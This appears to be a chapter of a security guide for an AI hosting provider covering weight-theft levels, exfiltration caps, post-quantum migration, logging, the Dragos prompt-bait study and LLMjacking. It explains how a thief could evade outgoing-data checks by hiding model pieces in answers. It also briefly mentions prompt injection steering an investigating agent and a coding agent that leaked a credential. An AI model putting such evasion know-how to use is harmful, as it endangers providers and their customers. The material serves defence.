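Software packages are harder, because a modern service includes hundreds written by strangers, and a malicious one runs with all the permissions of the program that loads it. If that program keeps keys in its memory or settings, the package can read them. The provider can take several precautions:

- fix the exact version and fingerprint of every package, so that a build never picks up a new release unnoticed
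- download packages through an internal store that scans them first
- build software on machines that hold no live keys
- refuse model files in formats that can run code when a program opens them

Anthropic's 2024 plans went further. They would require software packages to carry a record of where they came from, and would allow only approved software to run on employees' computers.

Many teams also wait about a week before accepting a new release, hoping someone else will find any malicious code first. But this delays security fixes too. Google Cloud advised fixing newly disclosed flaws within 72 hours, and a provider that waits seven days for every release will miss that deadline by four days. The sensible compromise is to wait by default but let a named engineer approve a security fix early, after reading what changed.

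An AI gateway involves the problems of both keys and packages. This software sits between a company's programs and several model providers, and gives the programs one interface to all of them. It also sets budgets, records usage and holds the providers' keys so that the programs don't have to. Without a gateway, a company with 40 programs that each use three model providers may have 120 keys stored in 40 places. With one, each program holds a single gateway key with a small budget, and staff can revoke that key in seconds.

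The same design gives anyone who breaks into the gateway every model provider's key and lets them read prompts as they pass through. Stolen keys sell easily, so the gateway is an obvious target. The gateway is also often a free software package that depends on many other packages.

Network restrictions are unusually effective here because the gateway has a fixed address. The company can ask each model provider to accept its keys only from that address, so a thief who copies the keys can't use them elsewhere. The company should also keep the gateway's administration page off the public internet, fetch keys from a secrets store when needed, and run a second gateway for experiments. It still needs to know how the 40 programs that depend on the gateway will work if it fails. Hurriedly giving them the original keys would bring back the problems the gateway was meant to solve.

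### Choosing a level of protection for model weights

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 ways to steal a model, from exploiting old software to bribing staff and armed break-ins. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, and each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

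| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
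| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory even while working on it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. RAND's experts strongly agreed that it was valuable, but in mid-2024 they judged it not yet ready for production.

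The right security level depends first on whether the weights are secret. Once a developer has published a model, protecting a copy from theft has no value. The invented provider runs published weights, so it only needs to protect the base model against tampering, which it does by checking the file's fingerprint. Its own fine-tuning is worth protecting from competitors, and SL2 is a reasonable target for that.

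For a secret model, the provider should consider who would want to steal it and what they could do with it. A competitor or a disgruntled employee may want a model that writes good marketing copy, but the theft of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon could also harm people who have no connection to the provider. In both cases, SL2 leaves a gap because it doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level. A provider that wants to stop its own staff from selling the weights needs SL3.

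RAND recommends getting one security level working properly before paying for the next. It also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, even excellent encryption won't stop a bribed engineer who has permission to copy the model weights.

The levels don't cover the know-how behind a model, some of which an employee could give away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five levels for that know-how.

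### What laboratories and the EU code commit to

The EU's code of practice sets a minimum security goal of stopping insiders and outside groups without state backing, which is close to SL3. Signatories can aim higher, but the code doesn't oblige them to plan for a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic's public commitments are more detailed and show how far a leading laboratory has promised to go. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company will keep or improve the protections it calls ASL-3. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, it recommends that the industry reach roughly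 SL4, but commits itself to protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses.

In May 2025 Anthropic amended its ASL-3 standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, as well as insiders working for a state, from the threats it covers. Earlier, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders under state control. The standard is narrower than SL3 on this point. The controls Anthropic planned for ASL-3 are still demanding. Nobody would have permanent access to the weights, and an employee who needed them would have to give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. The plans also include fake weights as bait for intruders.

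Anthropic recommends SL4 to everyone but does not promise it for itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if others match them, since it might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

The argument is partly right for weights, since stopping a thief achieves little if a rival's equally capable model is easier to steal. But the argument is weakest for the company with the best model, because a thief has no substitute for that model. That company therefore has the most reason to protect its newest model better than its rivals protect theirs. The policy allows this, and Anthropic has had ambitious security research projects under way since April 2026, but a research project is a much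 weaker promise than a required level of security.

### Limits on outgoing data

Frontier models are large files, so a provider can gain time to notice a theft by limiting how fast the machines that hold the weights can send data out. The time needed to copy a model is its file size divided by the transfer speed. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours.

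| Speed available to the thief | 1 terabyte | The same model compressed to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |

The last column matters because a thief can store each of the model's numbers less precisely, often with a modest loss of quality, and so transfer only a quarter as much data.

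Suppose the invented provider agrees to host an unpublished one-terabyte model and moves all its traffic to it. Customers receive about 500 text tokens per request at roughly four bytes each, or 2 kilobytes. Ten million requests a day then need 20 gigabytes of output, which is an average of 1.9 megabits per second. The provider allows for busy periods at three times the average and sets the cap at 6 megabits per second, or 65 gigabytes a day. A thief who leaves customers' answers alone has the other 45 gigabytes a day to use:

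1,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 22 days for the full model, or between five and six days for the compressed one.

That is useful only if staff notice in time. A good check is to compare the bytes that leave the machines with the text tokens the provider bills. On the first full day of this theft, 65 gigabytes would leave the machines but only 20 gigabytes of answers would be billed, and the thief would have less than 5% of the uncompressed file. A cleverer thief could hide pieces of the model inside answers to accounts he controls, so that the bytes match the bills, but the cap and the limits on each account would still apply.

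The cap has to cover all the machines together. If fifty machines may each send 6 megabits per second, a thief who controls them all could finish the theft in about seven and a half hours. The cap also has to run on a separate device, because an intruder who controls a machine can switch off a limit that runs on it. RAND therefore asks for hardware-enforced limits at SL4.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about capping the amount of data that can leave the machines holding a model. Some thought a cap would be an extremely useful defence that barely affected customers, while others thought it would be ineffective and harm legitimate use. Both may be right, depending on the service. Text is tiny compared with a model's weights, so a text service could work under a tight cap. But if a service handled ten million requests a day and one in ten returned a one-megabyte image, the images alone would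 total a terabyte a day. A cap loose enough to allow that would also let an attacker copy out the whole model in about a day. A provider that sells images should therefore generate them on machines that don't hold the text model.

Caps do very little to protect small files. If the provider stores its fine-tuning as a separate one-gigabyte file, a thief could copy it under the same cap in about half an hour. Caps also don't stop someone from physically carrying away a backup tape or disk.

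### Can any company withstand a determined state?

In 2024 RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It didn't think ordinary commercial products could defend an internet-connected system against a capable state determined to get in. It expected companies to need help from national security agencies, and some of the work to take years.

RAND lists breaches at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. A state may pay a great deal to find a secret flaw in widely used software, but it can then use that flaw against many companies at little extra cost. Because intelligence services try to hide their successes, public cases probably understate how often they succeed.

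Some experts told RAND that the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the strongest states. Experts also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, with some thinking such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. These disputes are hard to settle because the people with the best evidence work in intelligence services and rarely publish it.

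*Securing AI from exfiltration*, from the newsletter multipliercg, describes the SL5 Task Force, which is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies could adopt. Anthropic promises in its policy to research "unprecedented levels of security" against the best-resourced attackers. Both treat protection at this level as still to be developed, so a provider that claims to have it today should expect hard questions.

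Attackers have improved too. RAND sorted them by the people and money they had in 2024. Since then, an autonomous AI agent system has carried out the whole attack on Hugging Face. If capable models let criminals do work that once needed a state's staff, a provider that planned its defenses against criminals in 2024 may now need some of the SL4 controls.

For most providers, it is practical to assume that a state could get in if it tried hard enough, and to reduce what it would find. The hypothetical provider has no secret frontier model, but it can read the email of thousands of companies, and a foreign intelligence service might want that email more than a model. Storing less of it protects customers even if every security control fails.

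### Moving to post-quantum encryption

Encryption protects keys, mail and weights in transit. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

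Post-quantum encryption is designed to resist quantum computers, which could in principle solve the mathematical problems behind much of today's public-key cryptography. Computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret over an open line and to check each other's identity. The new post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics. Until now, many companies planned to switch in the 2030s. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier.

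Governments also pushed for the switch to post-quantum cryptography that week. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency had urged operators of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, and to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that many websites use. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) has the support of eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A provider that rents machines from one of these companies will have part of the switch made for it.

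The reason to start before an attack is practical is that an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and read it later. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, the agency says adversaries are already collecting it. Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the years the switch will take, and *z* the years until someone can break the old encryption. The data is at risk if

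*x* + *y* > *z*.

If a bookkeeper's mail should stay private for seven years and switching to new encryption takes one year, the old encryption has to hold for eight. Nobody outside a few organisations can now estimate with much confidence how long it will hold, so the provider can only work on how long the switch takes.

The provider should first list where it uses public-key cryptography, including customers' connections, links between its own machines, staff logins, software signatures and the keys that protect backups. It should upgrade connections that carry customers' mail over the public internet first, because others can record them. For these connections, it can use a hybrid method, which combines an old and a new key exchange so that an attacker has to break both. NIST's ML-KEM-768 adds about 2.3 kilobytes to the start of a connection, so even if each of the provider's 10 million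 daily requests opened a new connection, the added traffic would total only 23 gigabytes a day, or about 2 megabits per second. Most of the effort goes into finding and testing old programs that can't handle the new method.

Staff can misread their progress in switching to hybrid key exchange. The usual settings page lists a "cipher suite", such as TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256, which ETSI gives as an example for protecting data in transit. In the current version of TLS, that name doesn't cover the key exchange, so a connection can show the same suite before and after the switch. The provider should log the key exchange and track what share of connections uses the hybrid method. It sets a target of 95% by 30 June 2027, makes its head of infrastructure responsible, and lists the customers whose software is delaying the switch.

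The new algorithms may need replacing one day too. ML-KEM rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic had published new results on lattice cryptography only days before the joint statement, and NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remains confident in its standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that researchers expect attacks to improve and that the NSA wants operators to build systems that make algorithms easy to swap. For the provider, this means keeping the choice of algorithm in one shared setting that every program reads, and practising a change on a test system. The NSA also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so a contract for network or key-storage hardware should require the seller to show that an update can replace its algorithms.

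## Deciding what to log, how long to keep it and who may read it

Staff have to decide what to log before they know what they will need to investigate. If a customer disputes an August bill in November, staff can use only what the service recorded in August. An intruder may read the same records, so staff need to consider how useful each field would be to an intruder as well as to an investigator.

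### The record of one request

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its basic record is a span, which covers one step of work and holds the step's start and end times and a list of named fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each call in which a model produces an answer or asks for a tool. The bookkeeper's invoice request, with a dozen model runs and the mail searches between them, would produce about two dozen spans with a shared ID. OpenTelemetry calls such a linked group a "trace" even if it contains no prompts or answers, so an engineer who promises "full traces" may mean much less than an investigator expects.

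| What to record | OpenTelemetry field | What an investigator uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Time and shared ID | Part of every span | Putting an agent's steps in order |
| Account and access key | None in the AI conventions; the provider adds its own | Finding whom to call and which key to switch off |
| Source address | `client.address`, from the general conventions | Telling a key's owner from a thief |
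| Model and version | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Finding every customer a faulty version served |
| Filter scores | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` for answers; the provider adds one for prompts | Learning why the service passed or blocked a request |
| Tool calls | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Seeing what the agent did |
| Text token counts | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Settling bills and spotting bulk use |
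| Text | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Reading what the customer asked and the model answered |
| Fingerprint of the text | None; the provider adds its own | Checking whether a known text passed through |

The log has two model fields because a program often asks for a model by a general name and the service picks the exact version. The service should also log rejected requests, since a thief testing stolen keys causes many rejections.

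The provider should log an ID for the access key and never the key itself. NEAR AI (2026), a hosting provider, had to revoke two customers' keys after an intrusion in November because its logs had exposed them.

A fingerprint is a hash of the text, like the ones the provider stores in place of customers' keys. Staff can use it to check whether a prompt that a customer later produces matches the logged one. This only works for exact copies, because changing one character changes the whole hash. An ordinary hash also protects short texts poorly, since someone who knows that a message contains only a six-digit code can hash all million possibilities in about a second. The provider should use a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret, and store that secret away from the logs.

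The conventions are still changing. They have moved to their own repository, and TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure software, notes that their status is still "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, an older version, uses the field `gen_ai.system` for the company behind the model, while Coralogix's *Span attribute inventory* uses the newer `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for one name misses records that use the other, so each span should include the version of the conventions it follows.

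OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's software records prompts and answers only if an engineer switches that on, according to the database company Greptime (2026). This default is sensible for privacy, but a team that never checked it may find out during its first investigation that it has no record of either.

### Storing the text or leaving it out

The invented provider's requests average 8 kilobytes of text and 1 kilobyte of metadata, which is everything in the table except the text itself.

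- **Text:** 10 million × 8 kilobytes = 80 gigabytes a day, or about 14 terabytes in 180 days.
- **Metadata:** 10 million × 1 kilobyte = 10 gigabytes a day, or 1.8 terabytes in 180 days.

At an illustrative price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 180 days of text would cost about $290 a month. A searchable database would cost several times more, but the provider could still afford it. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to delete text.

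This calculation assumes that the service stores each piece of text once. Suppose an agent's prompt starts at 8 kilobytes and grows by 4 kilobytes before each further run. By the twelfth run the prompt is 52 kilobytes long, but a logger that saves the whole prompt every time has stored 360 kilobytes. With a million such agent requests a day, each taking a dozen runs, saving the whole prompt every time would raise the daily total from 80 gigabytes to nearly 390 gigabytes.

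One reason to keep text is that metadata rarely shows intent. Cisco's researchers studied hackers' AI chat logs, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker who used an AI tool to turn public information about a software flaw into an automated system for harvesting credentials. The hacker scanned 9,180 machines and took credentials and source code from 54. A log of token counts might not have distinguished this person from a busy programmer. Text also helps after a breach, because the provider can tell each customer exactly what the intruder could have read.

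The argument against keeping the logs is the amount of sensitive data an attacker could steal from them. Harmonic Security examined a million prompts and 20,000 files that employees had sent to AI tools. SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI* reports that more than 4% of the prompts and nearly 22% of the files contained sensitive information. If the provider's customers behave similarly, it receives 400,000 sensitive prompts a day and would hold 72 million after 180 days.

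Every copy of logged data needs its own expiry date and the same access rules as the original, because a short retention period on the main log doesn't delete copies stored elsewhere. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notified customers of an incident involving prompts from June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff had permission to collect samples for software testing and put them in a private repository on Hugging Face. A coding agent then published a credential for that repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples.

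### Zero data retention

Zero data retention usually has exceptions. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes it as not "routinely" storing prompts and answers, so customers should read the exceptions before they assume that nothing is stored.

Some features, such as uploaded files, saved conversations and overnight batches of requests, can't work without storage. Providers also keep some safety records. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI kept images its scanner flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers. Laws and court orders can require providers to keep more data. Providers normally keep billing metadata as well.

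Customers can easily choose the wrong setting. OpenRouter is a gateway that passes requests to many hosting providers. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), turning off training in its account settings excludes providers that train on customers' data but not those that store it. A customer who wants zero retention has to ask for it separately.

A provider can still investigate much of an incident without the text. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm has zero data retention and reports that the agent sent an invoice to a stranger. The metadata would show which key and model version the agent used, and that it searched her mail at 10:02, opened four messages and sent one at 10:03. It would not show the hidden instruction that may have caused this. But the four messages are probably still in her mailbox, so she can hand them over. If the service fingerprinted each message, staff can confirm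 that the model read these four. The contract should say whether the provider may keep such fingerprints.

Filters also keep working, because they score the text while the service is processing it. But if staff learn in June what a new kind of misuse looks like, they can't search May's prompts for it.

### The Dragos experiment

Customers mostly have to take a provider's word that it deletes their prompts. The industrial security company Dragos found a way to detect some cases where a provider has kept them. Moore (2026) published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November.

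From July to November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained bait that existed nowhere else. The bait included kels for Amazon's cloud (AWS), host names, links and passwords (Cornelißen, 2026, *Dragos*). The AWS keys were real but belonged to empty accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). When someone used a key, Dragos could look up which prompt had contained it and which service had received that prompt.

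Attackers were inside at least three hosting providers, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the thief took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained about 200 AWS keys, and the thief tested some of the keys within hours. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that some of these requests were rejected before a model ran. The thief was therefore probably copying traffic as it arrived, before any deletion rule could apply.

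Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace where resellers compete on price, some sellers turned on request logging and kept what customers sent. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on Dragos's test servers. Another quietly added about 1,000 text tokens to every prompt, which a customer could notice by comparing its own token count with the bill.

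An unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened links from more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those sent with privacy settings for no data collection or zero retention. In one case someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after the request, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

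The experiment can't show how common such leaks are. It detects a theft only when someone uses the bait, so it would miss anyone who copied prompts and only read them. The three breaches it found are therefore a minimum. Schneier (2026), in *Privacy Violations in LLMs*, quotes Dragos's summary, which omits the number of providers tested, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

An opened link is also weaker evidence than a used key. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, responded that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in a security log and automatically opened some of them. Some of the requests were marked for zero retention. MiniMax said it had found no sign that prompts or answers reached third parties, apart from the opened links. Even if that is the whole explanation, the company stored links from requests that customers thought it would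 not retain.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers from its gateway and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for continuous use.

Any provider can do the same with its suppliers and its own logs. If a thief copies a random 1% of requests and tries every key in them, 300 planted keys give a 95% chance that the thief tries at least one (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). The invented provider can send that many from test accounts in a morning.

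### Setting retention periods

Large providers published the following retention periods in 2025 for business customers who use their APIs. The providers revise these terms often, so a buyer should check the current ones.

| Provider | Ordinary prompts and answers | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Where the law requires |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Up to two years for text flagged as breaking its rules, seven for the classifier scores |
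| Google (Gemini) | 55 days, to detect abuse | Where the law requires |

A court can override a provider's retention period. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to preserve new conversations ended in September. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

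Legal minimum retention periods mostly concern event logs. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The EU's AI Act sets the same minimum for the automatic logs of high-risk systems, once those duties apply. Neither rule plainly requires a provider to keep the full text of every prompt. But EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, though it sets no fixed period.

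Six months can be as long as 184 days, so a 180-day retention setting can accidentally break a six-month rule. The invented provider is not yet subject to either minimum. If it enters China, it should raise its retention period to 190 days, which adds only 100 gigabytes of metadata.

| Record | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text of ordinary requests | 30 days | 2.4 terabytes |
| Metadata | 180 days | 1.8 terabytes |
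| Text needed for an open case | Until the case closes, with a review every 90 days | Small |
| Text under zero data retention | None | None |

The provider keeps metadata longer than text because intrusions can last for months. The earliest breach in the Dragos experiment had been running for about four months when Dragos published. Text kept for 30 days would have missed its beginning, but metadata kept for 180 days would have covered all of it. Thirty days is still long enough for most customers to see a monthly bill and complain. If the provider keeps backups of the text for another 35 days, its real retention period for text is 65 days, and it should say so.

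### Keeping secrets out of traces

The best time to remove a secret is before the trace is written to disk. Scanners that find leaked keys in code can also check prompts and answers, and replace each secret with a label such as "AWS key". If the label includes a keyed hash of the secret, investigators can tell when the same secret appears in several traces without being able to use it. Stored traces from the coding tool Cursor, which were later found to contain credentials, seem not to have been filtered this way.

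Scanners don't catch every credential. If a service receives 10 million requests a day, one in a hundred contains a credential and the scanner catches 99% of those, it still misses 1,000 a day, and a 30-day store would hold 30,000. Most of the missed credentials will be in ordinary words, such as a message saying that the office password is the dog's name and a year. The provider can measure its scanner's miss rate by sending known secrets through test accounts and searching the stored traces for them.

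Private links need the same treatment, since anyone with the link to a shared document can often open it. Security tools should not automatically open links from prompts. Apart from the privacy problem, opening one may use up a one-time login link or confirm an order.

### Who may read traces

By default, nobody at the provider should be able to read a customer's traces. An investigator who needs them gives a case number, and a colleague approves access to a stated period of one account's traffic, such as three days. The permission expires automatically after a day. In an emergency, the engineer on call can open traces immediately, and someone outside the team reviews that decision the next working day.

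The system also logs every search, and someone who doesn't run searches should check that log. A weekly comparison between searches and open cases takes little time and will show any search that matches no case, such as an employee looking up a former partner. Most reviewers of flagged requests need only the flagged passage, not the customer's name.

The same limits should apply to AI agents that help with investigations. A prompt injection in one trace could cause an agent to leak other traces, so the agent should have access only to the case it is working on and no way to send data out.

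### Protecting logs against tampering

Intruders who gain control of a machine often delete its logs. The machines that run the model should therefore send each record straight to a separate cloud account, where they can add records but not change or delete them. Different administrators should run that account so that one stolen login doesn't give access to both the machines and their logs.

A hash chain makes later changes visible. The software computes a hash for each record from the record's content and the previous hash:

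*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, record *n*)

If someone alters record 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole store could recompute them all, so every minute the software also sends the latest hash to a place the intruder can't reach. At the invented provider, each hash sent would cover about 7,000 new records.

The chain can't detect a record that was already false when an intruder wrote it, or a request that the machine never logged. To find missing records, staff can compare the number of logged requests with the number billed, and raise an alert if a machine that serves customers stops sending logs.

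The provider can protect the log against deletion and still keep its promise to delete text after 30 days if it encrypts each account's text with a new key every day and destroys each key 30 days later. The encrypted text stays in the chain, but nobody can read it. For 50,000 accounts over 30 days, the provider must store 1.5 million keys of 32 bytes each, or 48 megabytes.

### Studying conversations in groups

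Staff also want to know how customers use the service overall, including in ways no filter is designed to detect. They could find out by reading a random sample of conversations, but that would intrude on people's privacy. Anthropic published an alternative called Clio in December 2024.

In Clio, a model writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details. Software groups descriptions with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The software then drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes summaries that might identify someone. An analyst sees that several thousand people asked for help with supplier invoices, but not which people or which suppliers.

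Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam with similarly structured prompts, none of which had looked bad enough to flag on its own. The company has since used the method in other misuse investigations and in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. In misuse investigations, a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts, so users have less privacy than they do in the published statistics.

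The privacy protection depends on models following instructions well and has no mathematical guarantee. The minimum group size also hides small groups of attackers. If the invented provider shows only groups of 50 or more accounts, a ring of 20 accounts won't appear. The provider could let its misuse team see smaller groups under the same approval rules that apply to individual traces.

Clio analyzes the text of conversations, so it can't cover any that a provider has already deleted. But Clio's summaries can be kept after the text is deleted, so the invented provider, which runs the analysis weekly, can still compare this month's uses with last year's.

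## Detecting stolen access and hijacked computing power

A provider can use these logs to find access keys that someone other than the customer is using. This kind of theft, known as LLMjacking, has become an organised trade, and a provider that knows how it works can catch a stolen key at several points before the bill arrives.

### From stolen key to cheap subscription

Security researchers first described LLMjacking in May 2024. At the time, it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to the AI Incident Database. By early 2026, thieves were selling access through open marketplaces (Morin, 2026, *LLMjacking*).

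In the cases that Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published on 2 November 2026, thieves most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes one group that built a fake application portal. The group told visitors to copy a block of text from the real AI service and paste it into the portal. The text contained the credential that kept the visitor logged in, so the thieves needed no password or second factor.

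Attackers also use malware to steal access keys. Okta, which sells login software, searched a seller's free sample of data that malware had taken from 5,871 machines. It found 24 working keys for AI services and thousands of unexpired login sessions. Other thefts take very little effort. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, lost a key in March after a researcher ran agents on a personal cloud machine and a bug silently disabled the login check on its site. The attacker found the site and asked an agent for its key.

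Thieves then check whether a key works. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr describes decoy machines that handed out fake Amazon credentials. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and tried to use them on Amazon's cheapest text model within ten seconds. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels did the same with another decoy, also within ten seconds. In *Beyond valid credentials*, McCloskey (2026) found two scripts that test lists of Amazon credentials, trying each one in several regions and saving those that can run a model.

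Working keys go into a pool behind a proxy, which is software that passes requests along. The reseller's customers send prompts to the proxy, which forwards them using a stolen key and counts the use. When one key stops working, the proxy switches to another. Google calls these services "LLM Mixers", and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls them "transfer stations". Unit 42 has handled cases in which thieves added exposed credentials to a pool within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them.

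Buyers of stolen access want a low price, anonymity or models they can't get in their own country. Some competitors also use resold access for distillation. Google's report names a reseller called Jet Night, which advertised unlimited use for about $60 a month. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) compares this with $100 to $250 for a legitimate plan. Jet Night passed nearly $1 million in costs to one victim. It would have needed almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill, so its price makes sense only if someone else pays for the computing.

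Resellers also collect free trials. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes Poison Claude, a service that pooled $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud and had nearly 900 active users. At an AI video company with free trials, Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses, an average of about 14 a day from each.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the trade's size. Google gave no number of victims or incidents. Mandiant mentioned only "multiple incidents" this year, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). The large losses in different companies' reports can't be added up, because the $600,000 theft that Okta cites appears to be METR's, and the cases of nearly $1 million that Google, Unit 42 and Okta describe may overlap.

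### Signs a provider can look for

A thief who steals only a key can do little except send requests, but one who takes over a developer's whole account can also change its settings. The changes Unit 42 lists are creating keys, setting up models, removing billing limits and disabling alerts and logs. Developers also make each of these changes for legitimate reasons.

| Sign | Innocent activity that looks the same | What helps to tell them apart |
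|---|---|---|
| Sudden spending | A product launch, month-end bookkeeping, a large test | Whether the choice of model and the length of prompts changed too |
| New source network | A move to another cloud company, an employee travelling | After a move, the old network goes quiet; after a theft, both usually stay busy |
| New keys | A new project, scheduled rotation | In a rotation, the old key soon falls out of use |
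| Newly enabled models | Developers trying a new release | A trial usually starts with a few requests, a reseller with thousands |
| Removed limits | Preparation for a busy day | A call to a second administrator, using a number already on file |
| Disabled logging | A privacy review, an attempt to save money | Whether the same login also created keys or raised limits |
| Many unrelated users behind one key | A popular app, a company's AI gateway | An app's requests mostly open with the same standing instructions |

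Four of these signs are changes to settings, which request logs don't record, so the provider needs a separate log of who changed what and from where. Switching off logging in a customer's account should stop only the customer's own copy. Otherwise, a thief with access to the account could hide their activity from the provider.

A newly enabled model is an especially useful sign of stolen access when the customer has never used AI. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of Google's cases, the victim had never activated the AI services that the thieves used. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical incident.

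A proxy hides its users' addresses, so a stolen key with 1,000 users behind it may show only one source address. The provider can look at how the prompts begin instead. A bookkeeper's app opens every prompt with the same instructions from its developer, while a reseller's customers use dozens of apps with different openings. The provider can count the different openings sent with each key by comparing keyed hashes, even if it doesn't keep the text. A company gateway will also produce many openings, so staff should ask customers in advance whether they run one.

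The provider can also spot a thief testing keys from many accounts, which no single customer can see. Duggan notes that thieves test keys with requests for a single text token, which are too small to trigger a spending alert. Many customers send similar requests every minute to check that the service is up, but each checks its own key. A thief with a list may use one address to try keys from 40 unrelated accounts in a minute. Browser use can be another sign of theft. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a script testing a key, after which a person looked around the account in a web browser. An account that belongs to a program rarely needs a browser, though an engineer may open one to fix a fault.

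Signs are much more useful in combination. Suppose that on an ordinary day 500 of the invented provider's 50,000 accounts use a new network and 100 have a jump in spending. Perhaps ten innocent accounts would show both signs, because a customer who launches a product often moves to bigger servers in the same week. If the signs were unrelated, the number would be about one (50,000 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 1). Staff can phone ten customers a day, but they can't follow up the 600 alerts that the two signs would produce separately.

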